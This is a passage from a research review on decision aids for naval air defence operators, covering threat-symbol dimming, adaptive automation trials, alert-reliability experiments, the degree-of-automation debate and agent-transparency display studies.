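Stopping after six cues saves effort, but an attacker could exploit this. An aircraft that imitated an airliner on all six could keep a low threat rating even if its other behaviour was suspicious. It would also be harder to notice on a display that dimmed low-threat aircraft.

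In the dimming trial, 27 experienced US Navy personnel monitored a crowded airspace in a simulated air defence task and responded to aircraft they considered significant threats. Their responses to threatening aircraft were 25 per cent timelier with dimming than on an ordinary display. They also paid more attention to threats, and 25 of the 27 preferred the dimmed display.

In a longer account of the experiment, St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) report that dimming helped most with threats towards the edges of the display. This makes sense if operators mostly watch the area around their own ship, because a bright symbol among faint ones is easier to notice in peripheral vision. If a response normally took a minute, a 25 per cent reduction would give the crew another 15 seconds, in which an aircraft at 360 knots would fly 1.5 nautical miles.

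The benefit also depends on how many aircraft the software dims. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes a comparison of medium and high cut-offs for the threat rating. A high cut-off leaves fewer bright symbols to search but also dims aircraft that the algorithm rates as moderately threatening.

### When the algorithm rates an aircraft wrongly

The most obvious danger is that the software dims a real threat and the operator overlooks it. The Navy users distrusted the software's ratings and spot-checked aircraft, which St John and colleagues considered appropriate. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats, so the algorithm's mistakes seem to have changed few of their final judgements.

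This is encouraging, but an average over many aircraft can hide a rare and serious miss. Suppose the software has dimmed 40 aircraft, one of them wrongly, and the operator checks four of the 40 at random each minute, without repeats. The chance of finding the mistake is 10 per cent in the first minute and reaches 50 per cent only after five. An aircraft at 360 knots would have flown 30 nautical miles by then. Experienced operators do better than random checking because they know which aircraft look odd, but in a surge they might have no time to check at all.

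The users' distrust therefore helped make the design safe, but it may not last. An operator who has checked dimmed aircraft for hours and found nothing wrong has good reason to check less often, and a more accurate algorithm would strengthen that reason. In their work on checking automation, St. John and colleagues argued that a quick check should be easy enough for a busy operator, with the essential information always on the display. Dimming partly meets this requirement because every aircraft's position stays in view, but an operator who wants to know why an aircraft is dimmed still has to look further.

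### Sharing tracks between crew and software

The Dutch project aimed to change how much work the crew had to do. Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, were concerned that as navies reduced their crews, operators might have too much information during intense periods and might not build up enough awareness during quiet ones to step in when needed. Adaptive automation addresses both problems by giving the software more of the work when the crew is overloaded and returning it to the crew when the pressure eases.

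In the Dutch design, the software works like another member of the team. It assesses every track continuously, whether or not the operator is working on the same one, and the system stores both assessments. de Greef and Arciszewski describe four levels at which the software can take part in a task:

| Level | What the software does | What the operator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Makes its own assessment | The assessment, on request |
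| Consent | Compares its assessment with the operator's | A signal when they differ |
| Veto | Acts on its own assessment | A message about the action and a chance to intervene |
| System | Takes over responsibility for the task | No request for a decision |

At the consent level, for instance, suppose an operator identified an aircraft as an airliner ten minutes ago. The aircraft then leaves the air lane and descends, and the software changes its own assessment to "suspect". Because the two assessments now differ, the software signals the operator to look again. It would send no signal if the operator had already marked the aircraft as suspect, which avoids many alerts about things the operator already knows.

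The system divides work between itself and the operator by track and by task. For example, it could identify routine traffic while the operator identifies a suspect aircraft and decides whether to engage it. The aim is to remove the work that matters least to the operator's awareness. Users also set limits in advance, which Arciszewski and colleagues call "working agreements", so that the software cannot take on responsibilities the crew wanted to keep.

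### What makes the software step in

De Greef and Arciszewski use separate triggers for a single neglected track and for an overloaded operator. A neglected track triggers help when it crosses a critical distance, for example when an aircraft is still unidentified at a set range, or when the crew has not engaged a hostile missile that their weapons can still reach. These triggers work even when the operator has plenty of time but is distracted.

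Detecting general overload is harder. In *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski (2007) first considered how long an operator takes to acknowledge a signal. They analysed earlier recordings of Dutch warfare officers. One officer took 32.9 seconds on average, and adding the standard error of 3 seconds gave a threshold of 35.9 seconds, beyond which a slow response would be a reason for the software to do more.

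The threshold is based on the standard error, which measures uncertainty in the average, not the normal spread of individual responses. The standard error shrinks as more data come in, so with enough data the software would treat almost any response slower than average as a sign of overload. In one of the officer's scenarios, 7 of 21 responses were above the band around the average.

The signals were also too irregular to give a steady reading. In that roughly 25-minute scenario, there was a gap of more than seven minutes with no signals, and near the end five arrived within eight seconds. Software that relied on response times would have had no new evidence during the gap and would have detected the surge only after the officer had fallen behind.

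De Greef and Arciszewski therefore combined response times with other indicators, including the number of tracks on which the operator and the software disagree, the total number of tracks, and the number that are unknown, suspect or hostile. They also proposed projecting tracks forward to estimate how many would soon enter the operator's area, so that help could arrive before the surge.

Counting how often the operator disagrees with the software is close to a continuous test of awareness, and it doesn't require freezing the display. But it assumes that a disagreement usually means the operator's assessment is out of date, when the software may be wrong instead. If bad data led the software to misidentify a group of friendly aircraft, a well-informed operator would disagree with it more often. The system could then treat these disagreements as a sign of overload and give the software more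 authority just when it was least reliable.

### The trial with Dutch officers

Four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy tested the system. Each worked alone at a console with four touch screens and had to defend a simulated ship and identify the traffic around it. After a day of training, they completed scenarios of about 20 minutes each. Some involved conventional air and surface warfare, and others smuggling and a possible terrorist attack.

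Performance was clearly better when the automation could adapt. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, a 2010 paper on a trial with eight naval officers, reports that efficiency rose by 60 per cent overall and by 65 per cent in the more complicated, asymmetrical scenarios. It reports no negative side effects. The officers rated their workload and their trust in the system about the same with and without adaptation.

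Taking work away from officers did not make them feel less busy, and De Greef and Arciszewski found a likely reason when they analysed the runs without adaptive automation. In the smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous tracks than the conventional ones, the officers left more tracks waiting and responded more slowly to signals, but did not rate their workload as higher. They concluded that the officers kept their effort at a comfortable level by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk from everything else. One officer admitted that his ratings should have been at the maximum for much of the time, because he had not identified every track.

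Such behaviour is sensible for people who normally stand eight-hour watches and don't know how long the pressure will last. However, it makes workload ratings a poor guide to overload, because an officer who has stopped looking at half the map may report a manageable workload. In the adaptive runs, officers may have used the help to attend to more tracks instead of reducing their effort, which would explain better performance at the same rated workload.

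The efficiency gain doesn't show that the officers knew more. When software handles some of the tracks, the officer and software together can process more of them even if the officer learns nothing about the software's share. De Greef and Arciszewski list measures including response times, tracks handled and the operator's recorded identifications, but no separate test of comprehension or projection. Separate SAGAT questions about the software's tracks and the officer's own could have shown whether officers gained a wider understanding of the situation or lost awareness of the tracks they had handed over.

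### Recent work on uncrewed boats

No trial of these methods with naval air defence crews appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent study, *Designing by Degree* (2026), van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues designed displays for supervising uncrewed boats at sea. The study comes from TNO, the Dutch research organisation that also developed the adaptive system.

In one version, the software proposed tasks and the operator chose among them. In the other, the software chose and started tasks, and the operator could intervene only afterwards. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario with growing time pressure and had no clear overall preference. The researchers then designed a mixed version and showed it to two more experts. Its software gathers and interprets information and explains its proposals. It carries out routine manoeuvres itself but normally waits for approval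 before actions that affect safety or could escalate a conflict.

The opinions of four experts can help to improve a design, but they don't measure its effect on awareness. Van Tuijn and colleagues warn that operators may lose track of who is in control and may rely too much on the software's interpretation. The mixed version adds to the first risk because the software may also carry out a safety-critical action when a visible countdown expires, even if the operator has not approved it. An operator who is busy with another track could therefore authorise an action by doing nothing. The Patriot director in 2003 made a similar mistake about what his system would do next.

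### What each design removes from view

The three designs cannot be ranked by their reported gains. The 25 per cent gain for dimming is in the timeliness of responses to threats, while the 60 per cent gain for adaptive automation is in the efficiency of officers and software together. The Navy has given no comparable figure for HAIL with a stated measure. The designs also hide different things, so they can fail in different ways.

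| Design | What it takes away | What the operator can still see | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAIL | Equipment messages from the alert queue | The messages, on a separate board | Missing a fault that changes the meaning of other data |
| Dimming | The prominence of low-rated aircraft | A faint symbol for every aircraft | Overlooking a threat that the software rated too low |
| Adaptive automation | Some assessments and actions | The track and the software's assessment | Knowing too little about a track to correct the software |

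The unnoticed IFF failure on Gettysburg shows that equipment messages can be as urgent as messages about aircraft. Because they seem less urgent, the risk from HAIL's status board is easy to underestimate. Obermayer and Nugent had suggested using a fixed place to show equipment that keeps switching between working and failed, without interrupting the operator. That is reasonable for most faults, but an IFF failure deserves its own alert and a mark on every track without a friendly reply.

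Dimming aircraft on the map is less risky than deleting them, because the operator can still see them and overrule the software. Adaptive automation puts more demand on the operator's memory. An operator who takes back a track after ten minutes needs to know what the software assumed about it and has already done, but has not learned this by working on the track.

A future AI aid that combined the three designs would create a further risk if they all used the same threat rating. If the aid wrongly rated an approaching aircraft as harmless, it would dim the aircraft's track, place its alerts low in the queue and class it as routine work for the software. That single error would remove three chances for the operator to notice the aircraft. A safer combination would use at least one trigger that does not depend on the rating, such as the Dutch rule that any unidentified aircraft needs attention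 once it comes within a set distance of the ship.

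## Laboratory experiments on alerts and recommendations

Each naval trial changed a whole display or way of working, so none can show the effect of alerts or recommendations alone. In a laboratory, researchers can vary how often an alert is wrong, or how much of a decision the software makes, and keep everything else the same. But they usually test students in short sessions, on tasks much simpler than air defence.

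### Compliance and reliance

An operator can depend on an alerting aid in two ways. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. An operator complies by turning to a descending aircraft as soon as the aid flags it, and relies on the aid by leaving 14 other tracks alone because it has not flagged them.

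In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are correct, and reliance on how often the absence of an alert is correct. False alarms would then make people slow to respond to alerts, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Misses would make people watch the raw data more closely, leaving less attention for their other work.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this prediction on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to stop a target from drifting across the screen while also watching a gauge for faults. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and students had to work out its value and compare it with a safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, that changed every 30 seconds. After ten minutes of practice, they did 80 trials of 30 seconds each, half of which contained a fault.

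A spoken alert helped three of the four groups. One of these three had a perfect aid, and the other two had aids that were right in 60 per cent of trials. The researchers told the students in advance whether to expect false alarms or misses.

| Aid | Alerts in 80 trials | Alerts that were right | Time to report a fault after a true alert | Detection score (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Not applicable | 0.91 s on the same trials | 3.03 |
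| Perfect | 40 | 100% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 72 | 56% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 100% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

A higher detection score, d′, means that people were better at telling faults from normal readings. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect aid, because they checked the gauge first. They still reported 93 per cent of the faults that the aid announced, but despite checking, they also accepted about a third of the false alarms.

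Misses did not reduce compliance, as students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alerts as fast as those with the perfect one. However, they no longer assumed that no alert meant no fault. They watched the gauge themselves and caught 95 per cent of the faults the aid missed, but they steered less well as a result.

The prediction failed in one respect, because false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a fault, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But they steered badly even before any alert had sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for users of the miss-prone aid and 98 and 131 in the other two groups. Meyer and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they varied how often alerts and silences were right. In some other experiments, however, misses also slightly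 reduced compliance.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may never learn of a miss, so false alarms could damage their trust in the aid as a whole. The number of interruptions might also explain the result, because the false-alarm-prone group heard 72 alerts and the miss-prone group heard eight. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared similar aids in a simulated drone mission. Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, which fits either explanation.

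More time spent on the raw data does not necessarily mean better situation awareness. The students with false alarms looked at the gauge more, but they told faults from normal readings less well than students who had no aid. No one tested what the students knew about the rest of the task.

The delay was small, about 1.3 seconds, because the gauge was on the same screen as the steering task. An air defence operator who doubts an alert may have to hook the track, compare several cues and perhaps ask a colleague. If that takes 25 seconds, an aircraft at 360 knots travels 2.5 nautical miles. The experiment is therefore better evidence that operators will check alerts than of how long checking will take.

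### How reliable an aid has to be

In a 2007 review of earlier experiments, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70 per cent of the time is worse than no aid. Designers often want a single figure for how good an aid must be to be worth having, and this is the best known.

Bartlett and McCarley later found broadly the same thing in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*. They gave people aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 per cent of the time. The two better aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, but the 60 per cent aid did not. This puts the accuracy at which an aid starts to help somewhere between 60 and 85 per cent, though an aid that doesn't help is not necessarily worse than no aid.

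In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, an imperfect aid's effect on fault detection depended on the kind of error it made, which a single accuracy figure does not show. Both imperfect aids were right in 60 per cent of trials. Students detected faults less well with the false-alarm-prone aid than with no aid, while the miss-prone aid made no statistically significant difference.

The 70 per cent figure is even less useful in air defence, where hostile tracks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, an aid that never issues an alert classifies 99 per cent of all tracks correctly. The example aid described earlier classifies 95 per cent of tracks correctly, but only 16 per cent of its alerts are correct. The overall accuracy of both aids is well above 70 per cent. The laboratory aid that made people slow and inaccurate had a higher share of correct alerts than the example aid, at 56 per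 cent.

A navy choosing an aid would learn more from separate figures for the share of alerts that are right and the share of unflagged tracks that are harmless. It would need both figures for lulls and for raids, because they change with the share of hostile tracks. None of these experiments changed the share of real events partway through, so they can't show how quickly people would adjust to such a change.

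### Alerts that show likelihood

One proposed remedy for the cry wolf effect is the likelihood alert, which has several grades, such as "possible threat" and "probable threat", instead of being simply on or off. In principle, the operator can interrupt other work for a "probable threat" and leave a "possible threat" until later. The grade is also a small piece of explanation, because it shows how uncertain the aid's assessment is.

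In *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*, Colcombe (2006) compared two-stage and three-stage alerts in four experiments with a simulated cockpit display that warned of approaching aircraft. Participants did a steering or memory task at the same time. They did worse on both kinds of task when the alerts gave more false alarms, and the extra stage did not make up for this. Audible alerts quickly drew attention to the traffic display, but they also worsened performance on the other task.

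The wording of an alert seems to make little difference to how well people use it. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis, reports that people did about equally well whether an aid gave a yes-or-no answer or a graded one. Three further experiments presented the aid's judgement as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, or words combined with a position on the screen. The aid helped in every format, but people benefited far less than they could have.

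McCarley (2020) measured how much of a decision aid's help people fail to use. The aid was accurate, with a d′ of 3, or about 93 per cent correct if signals are present in half the cases, and it stated how certain it was. People working with it performed almost as poorly as the least efficient of the models used for comparison, and they used its judgement much less effectively than pairs of people use each other's. They often preferred their own opinion when the aid's was better. Automation bias is the opposite error, relying on an aid too much, and an operator could make both errors on different tracks.

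These experiments did not test likelihood alerts when several are waiting, which is when they should be most useful. The participants in the Flinders work judged one signal at a time, so they never had to decide which alert to open first. For an operator with 15 alerts waiting, a likelihood grade on each could shorten the wait for the urgent ones, even if it did not improve the judgement of any single track. McFarlane and Berger's alert manager helped operators choose from a queue, but it sorted alerts by type and did not show how likely each was to be true.

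### Alerts and awareness on an army map

Most alert experiments measure detection and response time, but *Automated Feedback and Situation Awareness in Net-Centric C3* (Barnett and Ross, 2008) reports two US Army experiments that measured situation awareness directly. Participants watched a simulation of the digital map that Army vehicle crews use to follow hazards, friendly units and reported enemies. An alerting program used a sound and an on-screen message to announce events such as a unit approaching a minefield or crossing a boundary.

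Six soldiers and 12 students took part in the first experiment, and 11 soldiers and 15 students in the second. Everyone did one 15-minute session with alerts and one without. Events came faster every five minutes, and each five-minute period ended with a SAGAT test and a NASA-TLX questionnaire. In the last part of the second experiment, an event occurred about every eight seconds, somewhat more often than alerts appeared on the Aegis console in 1996.

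The alerts made no significant difference to awareness in either experiment. In the second, participants scored 55.2 per cent on the SAGAT questions with alerts and 56.5 per cent without. This is firmer evidence than the similar result from the HAIL trial, because the Army published its scores. The statistics from the second experiment imply that the true effect was probably between a loss of 5 percentage points and a gain of 3. Each test had 12 questions, so a gain of 3 points is less than half a question.

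Students in the first experiment scored higher with alerts, and Barnett and Ross suggest that alerts may help novices more than experienced users. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between students and soldiers was not statistically significant and the students' gain did not recur in the second experiment.

Another explanation Barnett and Ross offer is that the questions did not directly concern the events in the alerts. For example, an alert might announce a new friendly unit, while the question was about how many units had reached the objective. That can only be part of the reason, because their sample questionnaire also includes questions on the location of the latest boundary violation and the latest minefield, and the program gave alerts about both.

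A simpler explanation is that the participants had nothing to do except watch the map, so they could notice most events unaided and learned little from the alerts. Barnett and Ross recommend repeating the test with a second task that competes for attention. Alerts might well improve awareness for an operator who is talking on two voice circuits while watching 15 tracks, but this experiment didn't test those conditions.

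In the second experiment, workload ratings fell from 55.0 to 50.3 out of 100 when the alerts were on, and the fall was larger among the soldiers. The messages disappeared by themselves after five seconds and nobody had to respond to them, so this result need not contradict the time budget, in which every alert adds work. Barnett and Ross think that participants felt less responsible for spotting danger because the program was also monitoring for it. If so, the alerts made the job feel easier without making anyone better informed, and an operator might be slow to notice an event that the program missed.

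### Priority, flashing and position

When many alarms arrive together, control rooms often colour them by priority. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated chemical plant with 80 alarms. The 92 participants, mostly engineering students, each dealt with three plant faults in tests of 15 to 18 minutes. One group saw every alarm in white. The others saw low-priority alarms in yellow, medium in orange and high in red.

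In the first test, people with coloured alarms and paper procedures rated the help they got in telling priorities apart at 4.4 out of 5, while people with white alarms rated it at 2.8. The gap was wider in the third and hardest test, at 4.1 against 2.2. But the white-alarm group was rating a feature its display did not have, so a low score was almost inevitable. Both groups gave the alarm list as a whole an average rating of 4.3 in the first test. Amazu and colleagues also measured awareness and performance but report only the ratings of support, which show that people noticed the colours and liked them.

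An alert's appearance may matter less than designers expect. Salmon and Klein (2010) compared alerts that flashed at different rates with alerts that did not flash in *Investigating Visual Alerting in the Maritime Domain*, a study for the operations rooms of Canadian frigates. Participants responded equally fast to all of them, and a second task slowed responses to every alert. When an alert moved to a new place on the screen, older participants and those with less experience of the task took longer to respond. This result raises a minor concern about the second TADMUS display, on which the alert buttons changed position whenever the priorities did.

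### Advice and the degree of automation

A recommendation takes over more of the operator's work than an alert does. Researchers describe this as a higher degree of automation, which rises as software does more of a task and as it takes on later stages of the task. The four stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. An alert such as "descending, now inside 50 miles" belongs to the first stage. "Probable military aircraft" belongs to the second and "Warn by radio" to the third, but this report calls both recommendations.

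An early experiment suggested that advice could reduce people's understanding of a situation. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave students navigation decisions to make with an expert system, an older kind of software that reasons from stored rules. At some levels of automation the system only advised, and at the highest it decided alone. People who had handed over the decision could still report the basic facts (perception, in the terms used earlier), but their comprehension was worse and they took longer to decide once the system failed. Intermediate levels, at which people still took part in the decision, preserved awareness better.

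Other experiments had conflicting results, including one by Endsley and Kaber in 1999 in which awareness tended to improve with more automation. Wickens, Linda Onnasch and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to find the overall pattern. More automation improved results while it worked and made them worse when it failed, which they called the "lumberjack effect" because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. They later summarised and defended the meta-analysis in a reply to critics, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

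| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These are rank correlations, which measure how consistently an outcome rose or fell as automation increased, but not by how much. Few of the original papers published effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by whether they differed significantly. With two conditions, a loss of three points on a SAGAT test would count the same as a loss of 30, provided both were significant. A designer therefore can't use the table to estimate how much awareness operators would lose by using an aid.

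The result for awareness is also uncertain. Five of the 11 experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The average effect was barely significant on a one-sided test and would not have been significant on the usual two-sided test. Some of the evidence was indirect, because the meta-analysis could count it as a loss of awareness when people followed wrong advice without noticing the error. Such behaviour is a reasonable sign of trouble, but treating it as lost awareness partly assumes what an awareness test is meant to find out.

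The researchers' main practical conclusion was that people cope better with a failure if they keep some part in choosing what to do. They based this on six experiments in which automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In those experiments, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. For air defence, this would mean that "probable military aircraft" is a safer message than "Warn by radio".

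The evidence for the −0.90 figure is limited, because only two of the six experiments tested a breakdown of the aid, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. Three of the six measured awareness. One found a loss and two found no effect, and their average of −0.24 is no worse than the average for all the experiments. The results are weak evidence that people perform worse without the aid once it has been choosing for them, but they do not show that awareness drops when the aid starts choosing.

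An aid can also fail by giving wrong advice instead of none. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared these two failures in a process control simulation. After several trials in which the aid was always right, it disappeared for one group and gave an incorrect diagnosis to another. Accuracy fell much further in the group given the wrong diagnosis. People who lose an aid know that they have to think for themselves. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the harder problem, because their computer kept classifying tracks with no sign that anything was wrong.

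### The dispute over nuclear crews

Most participants in the meta-analysis were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning had already questioned, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, whether such data should guide the design of complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the idea on licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The experiment compared manual work with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system.

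Jamieson and Skraaning found that crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. The crews' workload did not fall, and they handled failures equally well at every degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections in their reply, two of them central. The first is that a valve in the simulated plant stuck open while the procedure system kept working correctly. The lumberjack effect describes what happens when the aid itself fails, so it would not be surprising if a working aid helped a crew deal with a broken valve.

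The second concerns the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators marked which plant readings had been important. Wickens and colleagues point out that someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Similarly, an air defence operator might correctly say that altitude was important without knowing whether the aircraft was climbing. The measure may have reflected general knowledge of the plant, or which readings the procedure system had drawn attention to.

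The other objections are weaker. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the half of the model that predicts a benefit. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real loss. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed this too quickly. Those reports deserve attention as a warning from experienced people, but they are self-ratings and, like the questionnaire about important readings, cannot establish what the operators knew.

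The objections weaken the case against the model but are not evidence for it. Neither Jamieson and Skraaning nor the meta-analysis established whether professionals suffer from the lumberjack effect. The meta-analysis found only three experiments with experts and leaves the question open for real workplaces. The least disputed finding is that people perform better with more automation while it works. There is also fair evidence that novices do worse when a highly automated aid breaks down. Experiments with students give mixed support to the claim that advice lowers situation awareness, and no good experiment has tested it with professionals.

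Air defence crews face both kinds of failure, and sometimes a third that neither side of the dispute tested. If a radar breaks down and the aid reports it correctly, the nuclear results suggest that more help does no harm. If the aid misidentifies an airliner as a missile, the laboratory results are the better guide. The third kind occurs when equipment feeding the aid fails unnoticed, as the IFF equipment did on Gettysburg. An AI aid could then work as designed and still give confident, wrong advice.

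Designers can act on the laboratory evidence before the dispute is settled if the precaution has little downside. St. John's combination list is an example because it marked the suitable responses but left the choice to the officer.

### Advice from newer AI

Most of these experiments used simple aids whose errors the researchers had scripted. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues used software that generated its own advice, in the same simulated chemical plant as in the alarm study. The software combined a model built from expert knowledge with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work. When it detected a fault, it displayed the steps for dealing with it, with specific values that it updated as conditions in the plant changed.

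The researchers compared people with and without this advice (47 in total) and report that it reduced perceived workload and increased situation awareness. This appears to contradict the lumberjack model. However, as in the nuclear study, the simulated faults were in the plant and not in the AI, so the experiment shows what happens when the advice is useful.

The awareness questions are a further reason for caution. Amazu and colleagues asked participants why an alarm had sounded and what they intended to do, then scored the answers from 1 to 5. Participants with the AI had separate questions, such as what its suggestion was about and whether it was clear what they should do. They could answer those by reading the suggestion box, without looking at the plant.

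*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (2025) returned to automated procedures for nuclear operators but concentrated on workload and trust. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given professional operators advice from a current AI model, let some of that advice be wrong without warning, and then tested what they knew about the situation. Today's models are right far more often than the aids in older studies that were right 60 per cent of the time, so operators would have fewer errors to learn from. The older results suggest that operators would respond faster, check less and be less prepared for the first serious error.

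## Laboratory experiments on explanations, alone and with recommendations

An explanation might give an operator a reason to doubt wrong advice they are about to follow, but it might also make that advice more convincing. Researchers have found both effects, mostly in students and online volunteers, although a few have tested professional pilots and air traffic controllers.

### What an aid can show about its own work

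Several of these experiments build on a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts what an "agent" (software or a robot that acts with some independence) can show about itself into three levels, which correspond to Endsley's levels of awareness. The table applies the three transparency levels to the example aircraft that is descending towards a ship and has not answered the transponder challenge.

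| Level | What the aid shows | Example | Awareness it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, its goal and the action it proposes | "Proposing a radio warning" | Perception |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the limits it worked within | "No transponder reply, off the air lane, speed fits either type" | Comprehension |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | "An airliner should turn within five minutes; identity uncertain" | Projection |

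An aid does not have to show alerts, recommendations and explanations together. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, and could see the reasons later. They expected extra information to raise workload, because people have to read it. They did not expect it always to raise trust, because people should trust an aid less when the display shows that it is unreliable.

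The model describes what an operator knows about the aid, and knowing more about the aid does not prove that the operator knows more about the air situation. An operator could correctly state what the aid proposes, why, and what it predicts, without noticing that the aircraft has started to turn. Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, distinguishes awareness of the task, awareness of the AI, and awareness of how the person and the AI are working together.

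Endsley also distinguishes transparency from explanation. Transparency covers the present and near future, and supports awareness during the task. Explanation mostly covers why the AI did something earlier, and helps people build a mental model, or general understanding, of how the AI works. Telling the crew during a raid that "identity rests on one transponder reply" would be transparency. Telling them afterwards why the aid kept rating one type of drone too low would be explanation, and could prepare them for the next raid.

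A display for the control tower at Alicante airport makes a similar division. The software proposes the order in which aircraft should use the runway. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, arranged its explanations in four layers, each with a target reading time:

- an overview of the traffic, in less than 5 seconds
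- the proposed order and the main reason for any change, in less than 10 seconds
- the data behind the change, in less than a minute
- a log of every change, in one to five minutes, for use after the shift

Controllers had asked for this arrangement so that they could open the details when traffic was light. The times are design goals, not measured reading times. Even so, they show how little an operator could read during a surge, since the second layer alone would take up most of the time between alerts at the rate recorded on Aegis in 1996.

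### Adding reasons, forecasts and uncertainty

DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, found only five studies that compared different levels of transparency when it reviewed research on the subject. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) summarises several experiments from the programme that produced the three-level model.

In one experiment, participants watched a simulated scene for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They used four versions of the robot's display. The first showed basic facts, and the others added the robot's main reason for its actions, then its forecasts, then its uncertainty. The researchers asked participants SAGAT-style questions about the robot.

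Adding forecasts helped people understand why the robot acted as it did, even though the display already showed the reason, and helped them predict what it would do next. The gains were modest, and rated workload did not change. Also showing uncertainty brought no further improvement, and people knew the basic facts about equally well with all four displays. The summary gives no results for the threats that participants were also watching for, so the possibility that the fuller display drew attention away from them cannot be ruled out.

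Two other experiments tested software that planned missions for uncrewed vehicles defending a base. Students reviewed its plans and chose which to carry out. In the first, by Mercado and colleagues, they were best at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when the software showed its reasons and forecasts as well as the plan. They took no longer and did not rate their workload higher. The repeat separated uncertainty from the other forecasts. Performance was again best with the fullest display, but this time people took longer to respond.

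Helldin and colleagues (2014) ran the experiment closest to aircraft identification, in which people used an automated target classifier. When the classifier also showed how accurate its sensors were and how uncertain its classifications were, people classified more targets correctly and trusted it more, but they decided more slowly and had a higher workload.

Displayed uncertainty therefore helped in the planning and classification tasks but not with the robot. This may be because the first two tasks required people to accept or reject an answer, which is easier when they know how doubtful it is, while the robot study only required them to understand what the robot was doing. An air defence operator has to accept or reject identifications, so uncertainty should be worth showing. Whether the operator has time for the delay depends on how soon the track could reach the ship.

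### Six displays in a missile-defence game

In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2022), Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey tested the three-level model on a task that looks like air defence. In an online game, 180 people aged 18 to 34 protected cities by shooting at incoming missiles. About 30 per cent of the missiles were not heading for a city, and moving clouds hid parts of the screen. Each level lasted two minutes, with three missiles appearing every five seconds in the easy level and every four seconds in the hard level.

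Participants could aim by hand or leave the aiming to a software agent that made the right decision 80 per cent of the time. Everyone played one session without help, one with the aiming agent, one with a visual explanation, and one with both. The researchers divided the participants into six groups of 30 and gave each group a different visual explanation. Each level of the model had one "prescriptive" display, meant to guide people to a choice, and one "descriptive" display, meant to inform their own decision.

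The table shows results for people who aimed by hand with a visual explanation. Changes are in percentage points from the session without help. "Accuracy" is the share of the missiles they hit that really threatened a city.

| Display | Level and type | Change in threats hit | Change in accuracy | Trust (1–7) | Self-rated awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle for a threat, green shape for a non-threat | 1, prescriptive | −1 | −1 | 3.3 | 77.8 |
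| Number giving each missile's priority | 1, descriptive | +4 | +5 | 3.7 | 80.7 |
| Red squares, larger and more solid for higher priority | 2, prescriptive | +7 | +1 | 4.3 | 75.7 |
| Each missile's path and where it will land | 2, descriptive | +3 | +5 | 4.8 | 75.5 |
| Lines joining targets in the order the agent would aim at them | 3, prescriptive | −9 | −1 | 4.1 | 79.9 |
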